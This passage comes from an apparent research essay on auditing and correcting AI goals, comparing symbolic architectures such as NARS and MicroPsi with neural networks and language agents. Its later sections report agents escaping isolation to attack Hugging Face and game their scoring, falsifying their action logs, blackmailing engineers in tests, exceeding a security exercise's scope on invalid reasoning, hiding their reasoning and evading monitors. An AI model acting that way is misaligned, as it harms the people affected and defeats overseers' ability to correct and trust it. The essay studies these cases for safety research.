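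A fair comparison would need an architecture and a network of about equal ability. For example, researchers could train a Soar agent and a neural network on Sokoban until they solved the same share of new levels. They would then train some copies of each to pursue a hidden goal, such as keeping boxes out of one corner. The Soar agent would have to acquire this goal through experience, because an auditor could simply read a typed-in goal. Auditors who didn't know the goal would get equal time and the best available tools for each system. They would also examine copies with no hidden goal, so the researchers could count false alarms.

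The researchers should repeat the audit as both systems learn harder levels. Suppose auditors found the goal in 90% of the early Soar agents and 60% of the early networks. If the figures for the most capable versions were 50% and 45%, Soar's advantage would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5, and there would be little reason to expect written goals to help much in a far more capable system. If Soar's figure stayed near 90%, that would be the best evidence yet that explicit goals make a system easier to inspect.

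None of the existing comparisons includes both architectures with explicit goals and learned systems. Kotseruba and Tsotsos compare architectures with one another and leave out deep learning because they don't consider it a unified model of intelligence. Winikoff compares BDI agents with ordinary programs, and both are hand-written. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark contains only language models.

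## Whether changing a goal corrects the agent

An audit that finds a harmful goal is most useful if someone can then correct it. In a cognitive architecture, the repair may only require deleting a line or changing a number. A neural network has no such line to edit, so engineers either push its activations in a chosen direction while it runs or train it again. How well each repair works depends on how much other parts of the system sustain the old behaviour.

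### Deleting a top goal

Suppose OpenCog's preschool robot has learned that a quiet room pleases its teacher, and has derived the subgoal of hushing the children. It hushes them so roughly that the staff delete the goal "please the teacher". The robot may go on hushing them anyway. Goertzel calls this "subgoal alienation", where a subgoal outlasts the goal it served and in effect becomes a new top-level goal by accident.

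He describes people he knew who took well-paid, unrewarding jobs to save for another project, which mattered less and less to them until the job became an end in itself. He adds that for some of them money may have been the main goal all along. Someone who deleted an agent's goal and saw no change in its behaviour would likewise not know whether a subgoal had survived or the deleted goal had never had much influence. With a cognitive architecture, they could at least search the memory for the surviving subgoal.

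Deleting the subgoals along with the goal suits a BDI agent, whose subgoals are steps in a plan for the goal above them. It works less well when several goals share a subgoal. If a quiet room also helps the robot learn new facts, deleting the hushing subgoal interferes with its goal of learning, which nobody had objected to.

In NARS, several goals normally support the same derived goal. The hospital robot's desire to prop open the fire door drew on three goals: medicines, meals and battery life. Derived goals are independent of their parents, so if the staff withdrew the meals goal, NARS would not subtract its contribution. The staff would have to work out the effect themselves from a log of the derivations. Subtracting the contribution would lower the expectation from 0.86 to 0.84, just under the threshold of 0.85, so the door would stay shut.

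### Lowering the weight of a drive

A companion robot with MicroPsi's drives might keep interrupting patients who want to sleep. Suppose its needs for affiliation and energy both have a target of 1. Affiliation is at 0.6 with a weight of 2, so its urge is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Energy is at 0.5 with a weight of 1, so its urge is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the staff halve the weight on affiliation, its urge drops to 0.4, below the urge for energy, and the robot goes to its charger.

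This follows exactly from the formula, but the robot doesn't stay away. Its affiliation level keeps decaying while it charges. When the level reaches 0.3, the urge for company is 0.7, and the robot, now almost fully charged, sets off to find a patient. Halving the weight doubles the gap needed for a given urge, so if the level decays steadily, the robot will take about twice as long to reach the same urge. It will probably seek out the same patients as before, because the edit doesn't change its learned links between company and particular rooms.

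That may be all the staff wanted. But if they were complaining about visits at night, they changed the wrong number, because any weight on affiliation applies both day and night.

Editing a drive in Mikeda and Goertzel's design could also affect behavior unrelated to that drive. Their agent combines a fast decision process, dominated by the most urgent need, with a slower one that weighs several goals. The balance between them shifts with urgency and arousal, so lowering a heavily weighted need might make the agent more deliberate about other matters. A developer could estimate this effect beforehand from the agent's current state and the formulas that set the balance.

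### Adding evidence against a desire

In an illustrative example, the NARS robot's desire to prop open the fire door has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.89 after three derivations. The staff enter one contrary input with a frequency of 0.0 and a confidence of 0.9. Under Xu's rules, an anti-goal with the values (1.0, 0.9) would have the same effect.

NARS pools the evidence as it did for the three derivations:

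- The old desire has 0.89 / 0.11 ≈ 8.1 units of evidence, of which 0.9 × 8.1 ≈ 7.3 favour propping the door.
- The contrary input has 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 units, none of them in favour.
- The new frequency is 7.3 / 17.1 ≈ 0.43, and the new confidence is 17.1 / 18.1 ≈ 0.94.
- The new expectation is 0.94 × (0.43 − 0.5) + 0.5 ≈ 0.43.

The expectation was 0.86, so a single sentence has taken it far below the threshold, and the robot stops pursuing the propped door.

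The three beliefs that produced the desire are still in memory, so the robot can derive the same goal again whenever it works on the medicines. The staff have no reason to correct these beliefs, because they are true. NARS shouldn't count the old inputs twice, but the robot will get new inputs from new experience. The table shows how many new derivations, each as strong as the first three and independent of the others, would raise the desire back above 0.85.

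| Confidence of the contrary input | Expectation after the correction | Fresh derivations needed to pass 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 626 |

A firm correction therefore holds up quite well against new evidence, but it is more vulnerable to forgetting. *A General Theory of Intelligence* notes that the system constantly removes low-priority goals and that some reappear later. If NARS dropped the whole entry, including the correction, three more derivations could put the expectation back at 0.86. Xu also notes that evidence about an event holds only for a limited time, so if an implementation treats desires the same way, the staff would have to repeat the correction.

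The correction can also block something the staff want. Suppose a nurse with a stretcher asks the robot to hold the door open, and this enters NARS as a goal with the values (1.0, 0.9). The request alone would have an expectation of 0.95, but pooling it with the corrected desire lowers the expectation to 0.62, and the robot leaves the door shut.

The robot still has a desire to wedge open a second fire door. An anti-goal of breaking the fire regulations, combined with the belief that those regulations cover fire doors, would apply to every door the robot recognised as a fire door. To choose that repair, the staff need to understand why the robot's behaviour was wrong, as well as where its desire is stored.

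### Steering a network

Steering alters a network's activations as it runs. In the version that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use, the edit is

h′ = h + α n v.

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, v is a direction of length one, n scales the change to suit the layer, and α sets its strength. The direction v is computed by averaging the activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that suppress it. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

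When the behaviour is a character trait, such as flattering the user, researchers call the direction a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can extract one from only a description of the trait, and suggests that subtracting it could counter unwanted changes from training. Subtracting the vector looks rather like turning down a drive in MicroPsi, since both involve adjusting a number attached to a named trait.

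But steering along a direction also changes behaviours that its name doesn't describe. Ong and colleagues steered three open models and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a reliable effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect moved a score by 0.20–0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

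Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Engineers therefore can't predict side effects just by measuring how similar two steering directions are, because the similarity is the same whichever direction they use. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how the effect of steering would pass through the model's later layers. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of the cases they flagged.

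Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined a variant that adds the persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should write less of it into the weights. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on data that encouraged made-up facts. At the strongest setting, its score for making things up was still 70%, but the success rate of one set of harmful requests fell from 91.2% to 6.3%. The edit therefore affected refusals far more than the trait it was meant to control. Part of this unintended improvement may have come from undoing damage done by the fine-tuning data.

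The results for flattery were less reassuring. On the same model, one safety test showed no overall change, the score on a second fell from 67% to 61%, which was an improvement, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved in any of the experiments, so an engineer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single run.

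Some traits are also easier to steer than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits on two models and found that steering tended to amplify exaggerated and undesirable styles most easily.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Retraining changes a model's weights, and it can change much more than the trainers intended. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

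Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. They found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. They argue that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other bad habits.

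In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned. In a model without that training, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned. In misaligned models, the best single-feature edits reduced the rate to about 1%. But editing the features that caused misalignment most strongly did not always correct it, so a feature that can produce a fault isn't necessarily the one to turn down.

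Other attempts have repaired only part of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty corrected that trait, raising its score on an honesty test above its level before the training, but 24.2% or 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the steering method.

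In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of persona directions from a 14-billion-weight model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The misaligned share of its answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size made almost no difference. The model also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because the task was giving bad advice and Nadaf measured it on the same scale as misalignment, but the edit clearly affected more than the misalignment. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, as the model answered, misalignment fell by just 36%.

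### Retraining as a repair

The effects of training on bad examples can spread widely, so the effects of training on good ones might too. Wang and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on insecure code. After they retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Retraining on good health advice instead lowered the score nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels when retraining ended.

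This quick recovery may be partly due to the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of good and bad training and found that the quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

Anthropic's work on a fault that nobody planted is more relevant to an auditor. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

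Training on situations close to the test improved results on that test but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits, so the test became less useful as a warning of the broader problem, which remained. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice worked better. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations, the model did as well on the original tests as it had with about 85 million tokens of situations close to the test, and it did better on the separate audit.

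Retraining had an advantage here because its effects spread to new situations. Training an AI on conversations about other people's dilemmas reduced its own use of blackmail, whereas correcting NARS about one fire door did not change how it treated the next. But developers can't yet choose in advance how far a lesson will spread, and the same tendency led a model trained on bad car advice to suggest bank robbery.

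### Checking that the fault has gone

After editing a NARS desire, a person can see from the new values that the old desire is outweighed but not erased. A frequency of 0.43 with a confidence of 0.94 implies about 7 units of evidence still in favour, whereas a desire with no evidence would have a confidence of 0. To see whether the fault returns, the staff could run a copy of the robot through simulated shifts and watch that entry and any others that involve fire doors.

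Auditors usually have to check an edited network by asking it test questions, and the answers can be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment. The treated models did well on standard tests but became misaligned again in contexts that resembled their original bad training. An auditor without access to that training data might never think to test those contexts.

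A single overall score can also hide changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. An edit could therefore replace one fault with another and leave the overall rate unchanged. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that existing checks on steering each cover only some of the possible side effects.

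Looking inside the model helps to some extent. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. If a feature stayed active after a repair, that might similarly be a sign of a remaining fault, but only one connected with that feature.

Nadaf tested whether a fault was gone by trying to bring it back. In one experiment, Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, then added those directions to its activations in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the disposition, restoring it should have taken a larger dose than in the unedited model. It returned at the same dose, so the edit had left the disposition in place. This demanding test would also suit a NARS robot. The staff could give a copy new evidence in favour of propping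 the door and count the derivations it made before acting.

On present evidence, edits to explicit systems look more precise than edits to networks, but the comparison is uneven. The results for networks come from experiments on working models, while those for the fire door and the companion robot are calculated from published rules, in examples with a handful of goals. Changing one desire in a NARS with a network's range of abilities might cause as many side effects as Ong and colleagues found when steering one behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to edit such a system and measure the effect on behaviours they didn't intend to change.

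## Language-model agents with goals written in plain text

Some agents keep their goals in plain English and use a trained network to choose actions. These language agents consist of a language model and ordinary software that stores instructions, observations, plans and notes as text. At each step, the software puts part of this text into the model's prompt, the model writes the next action, and the software carries it out and records the result.

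A language-model agent's goal is explicit, and anyone who can edit a document can change it. But the agent relies on a network's weights to get from that goal to an action, whereas NARS uses published rules.

### The argument that language agents are safer

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the best-known case for this design in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex because it does most of the agent's thinking, but they say the agent's beliefs, desires and plans are the sentences in its files.

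*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town with 25 characters. Each character records its observations in English, occasionally draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day. The researchers gave a café owner the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and she invited her customers and decorated the café. An observer could read her files to find out why she was decorating.

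Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids some problems with reinforcement learning. A designer who trains a network by reward must express what they want as a score, and the network may score well without doing what they meant. Even when the score reflects what the designer wants, the network may learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level. A person can tell a language agent in English to get the coin, and its model was trained on enough English to interpret the instruction correctly.

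Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents are less risky than agents that learn their goals entirely from reward. They still see some risk, since people can give language agents harmful instructions.

The argument holds only if the sentences in the files control what the agent does. Even in the simulated town, they sometimes didn't. Of the 12 characters invited to the party, five came and three said a conflicting commitment kept them away. The other four said they were interested but never planned to go.

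A more serious reply is that the model has its own training history. In 2023, a language agent was typically a ready-made chatbot running in a loop. Companies now train models by reinforcement learning to complete long tasks, so a badly chosen reward can shape the model that interprets the agent's instructions. An auditor would not find the resulting habits by reading the agent's files. I think this removes much of language agents' advantage over other trained agents on the first two problems, though their files remain easy to read.

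Language agents have one practical advantage over most systems in this debate, which is that their written goals are easy to test. To see whether a goal matters, someone can change it in a text editor, run the agent again and compare what it does.

### Goal drift

An agent may follow its instructions at first and depart from them later in a task. Arike and colleagues studied this "goal drift" in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents traded stocks in a simulation and were given a goal in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the text. The researchers exposed the agents to competing objectives, or had them work on a different objective for a while before returning to the original one.

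The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Every model drifted from its goal to some degree. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the text got longer. This makes sense because the prompt contains the model's past actions as well as its goal, and after hundreds of trades the goal may be one sentence among thousands.

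*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals even under pressure. But when these models took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could see what it had done, many of them drifted too. Their instructions still stated the original goal, so an auditor who read only the instructions would have had no warning of the drift.

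Besides drifting, agents can depart from instructions by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats may pursue its assigned task very persistently but by unauthorised means. The written goal then predicts the result the agent aims for but gives little information about how it will get there, much as the hospital robot's three goals included nothing about a fire door.

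### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This could make up for a vague or incomplete goal, since an auditor could read why the agent chose each action. It helps only if the chain of thought mentions what influenced the choice.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

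They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to give that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Anyone reading the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer was rewarded.

These results may understate how much written reasoning reveals on longer tasks. A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a complicated project that way. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore see written reasoning as a valuable opportunity for safety. If a task is hard enough that the model must use the text as working memory, a reader can see at least some of what it is working out. They also call this opportunity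 fragile and accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how much a second AI, the monitor, can tell about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It finds that asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers improves the monitor's performance. An auditor who wants to know more about a language agent can therefore ask for more text, but the same network writes it, whereas an auditor of a NARS can look up another entry.

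### What 1,300 transcripts revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This led to the most detailed attempt so far to infer language agents' motives from their text. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

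Each agent had a clear written goal, which was to break into a particular program using one specified weakness. Its instructions said it would fail if it used any other approach. But the test designers estimated that about 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them made contact, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

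The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored them | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
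| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scoring was the main motive for about 60%. Cotra was surprised by how obsessively the agents reasoned about it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

A person would not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from the instructions alone, but would have learned a great deal by reading the agents' reasoning, without any tools for studying the network's activations. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope. One acknowledged this and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents took an interest in changing the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no similar interest in changing the written reasoning.

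Some agents did act on their doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent alerted anyone.

The agents also acquired goals from each other. Because their instructions and messages were both text, a request from another agent could work much like an order from a person. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that the investigators could trace to it. NARS would attach a list of input numbers to a goal derived in this way, whereas the investigators had to reconstruct the connections from messages.

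The agents' instructions did not mention helping one another. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they did. The team could not check this under the terms of the investigation. If the researcher is right, this is the kind of habit that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's critics worry about, because it came from training and was not written in any file.

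### How far to trust the inferred motives

Each transcript was readable, but the 1,300 together were far too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even if each were only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and about 65,000 hours for all of them. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, mostly by GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

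The researchers found that the model reading the transcripts often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, which could make the agent's motives look better than they were. They did not have time to check the classifications in the table carefully. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of an action, though all the cases they found were small, obvious tests.

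The investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not change its instructions and see whether it still joined the attack. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, knew that a hint had changed an answer because they had also run the model without the hint. The evidence about the Hugging Face agents' motives is mostly what they wrote, supported by what they then did. Ninety-seven of 100 agents mentioned the scoring, which is strong evidence that it mattered but weaker evidence about any motives they did not mention.

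Commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site, criticised the report's narrow scope and OpenAI's power to remove material from it. One worried that in future incidents no single transcript would show that agents were working together. An auditor who read each agent's goal and reasoning separately would then miss a plan spread across hundreds of agents.

### A reason that doesn't hold up

An incident in AISI's own testing shows that reasoning can be clear but misleading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

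Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies.

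The model's answers to direct questions make it hard to accept that the agent had good intentions and a false belief, as an auditor who read "these people are simulated" might conclude. Fisher and colleagues could prove that a BDI agent never intends something it believes will lead to harm, because the agent has one store of beliefs to check. A language agent can write one thing while acting and another when asked, and an auditor can't be sure that either text states what it believes.

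### The UK findings of December 2026

Even this imperfect evidence may be getting harder to obtain. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how far monitors can catch a particular AI system, and reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes some as weakening faster than AISI had expected.

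One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. This matters for Korbak and colleagues' hopes because reasoning is most informative when a model has to write it down, and models have to do so for fewer problems than before.

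Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The experiment measured what the models could do when asked, so it doesn't show that they would try to escape unasked.

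AISI also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases in one evaluation. It may not have behaved differently as a result. But if an agent does behave differently when it suspects a test, an auditor who tests whether it obeys its written goal learns less about what it will do in ordinary use.

Anthropic has looked for this effect inside the model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's audits. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that an internal awareness of being tested had influenced a particular choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it changed it for better or worse. *Where we are on evaluation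 awareness* adds that an earlier Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing any sign of this in its written reasoning. Someone who read only the text would have missed it, so language agents still need audits of their internals.

The trend varies by model. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was much more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading compared with its own reasoning, but Opus 4.7 did not seem to do this. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

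### Translating English into NARS

A system can also use a language model to handle the English and a symbolic reasoner to make the decisions. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Mina Gabriel and Pei Wang describe a process in which a model translates an English problem into formal logic, a conventional program translates the logic into Narsese, and OpenNARS for Applications works out the answer.

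They built a set of 1,000 problems to test and train such systems. The 400 easy problems need one or two steps of reasoning, the 300 medium ones three to five, and the 300 hard ones six to nine. Each problem asks whether a claim is true, false or uncertain. In one, Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and anyone who does both is artistic. The claim is that Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", because nothing connects being artistic with being innovative.

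The program that writes the Narsese follows fixed rules, so a person can find its mistakes by reading the rules. One rule splits "if A, then B or C" into two statements, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". For example, "if the corridor is blocked, the robot takes the lift or the ramp" would become one belief that the robot takes the lift when the corridor is blocked and another that it takes the ramp when the corridor is blocked. Gabriel and Wang point out that the two statements together are stronger than the original.

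They kept a problem only if NARS answered it correctly. This catches many bad translations, but probably not all. NARS reasons for 20 cycles before it receives the question, and if it returns nothing, the result counts as "uncertain". A faulty translation that prevented any answer would therefore pass whenever "uncertain" was correct. A wrong rule would also pass if the question didn't depend on it.

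Only the step from English to logic requires a trained network, and Gabriel and Wang have not yet measured how well a network does it. They have trained a small language model on their problems, but it predicts the answer without writing the logic. Their problems also concern facts, whereas an agent would need its instructions translated into goals. A network might translate "don't hurt anyone" into the flawed goal "not hurt!", and NARS would then apply its rules correctly to that goal.

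Still, an opaque network that only translates the goal would be better than one involved in every decision. It would finish translating before the robot acted, and an auditor could compare one English sentence with one sentence of Narsese. In a language agent, by contrast, the network interprets the goal again at every step.

*DriftScript* could make that comparison easier. The language replaces much of Narsese's punctuation with words such as "believe" and "goal", and a conventional program translates it back into Narsese. In 15 sample programs, it used 36% fewer symbols than Narsese, but this count of characters doesn't show that people understand the programs better. In 12 programs, the reasoner's output was identical for both languages, which suggests that the translation adds no hidden changes.

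DriftScript's examples also show that the goal sentence leaves out much of what determines the system's behavior. In one, the system twice observes that grabbing visible food leads to having it, and forms a rule. When it later sees food and receives the goal "have_food", it grabs the food. In another, it has to pick up a key before it can unlock a door. Whether it works this out depends on how many cycles it gets, how its memory ranks the relevant concepts and where the programmer sets the threshold for acting.

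### Linking Hyperon's atoms to neural activity

OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, would integrate neural networks more closely. Goertzel and colleagues plan to link Atoms in its store to activity in neural networks, so that a symbol can draw on what a network has learned. For the preschool robot, the Atom for a pleased teacher might be linked to activity in a network that processes faces and voices. The robot could then recognise a pleased teacher, which nobody could write adequate rules for.

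An auditor could still read the goal "please the teacher", but they would have to study the network to learn what would count as success for the robot. As with representation drift, the goal's entry would look normal even if the network responded to the wrong thing.

However, the link might make the network easier to study, because researchers could use the Atom to identify which pattern of activity to examine. They could then check which recordings of the teacher activated it.
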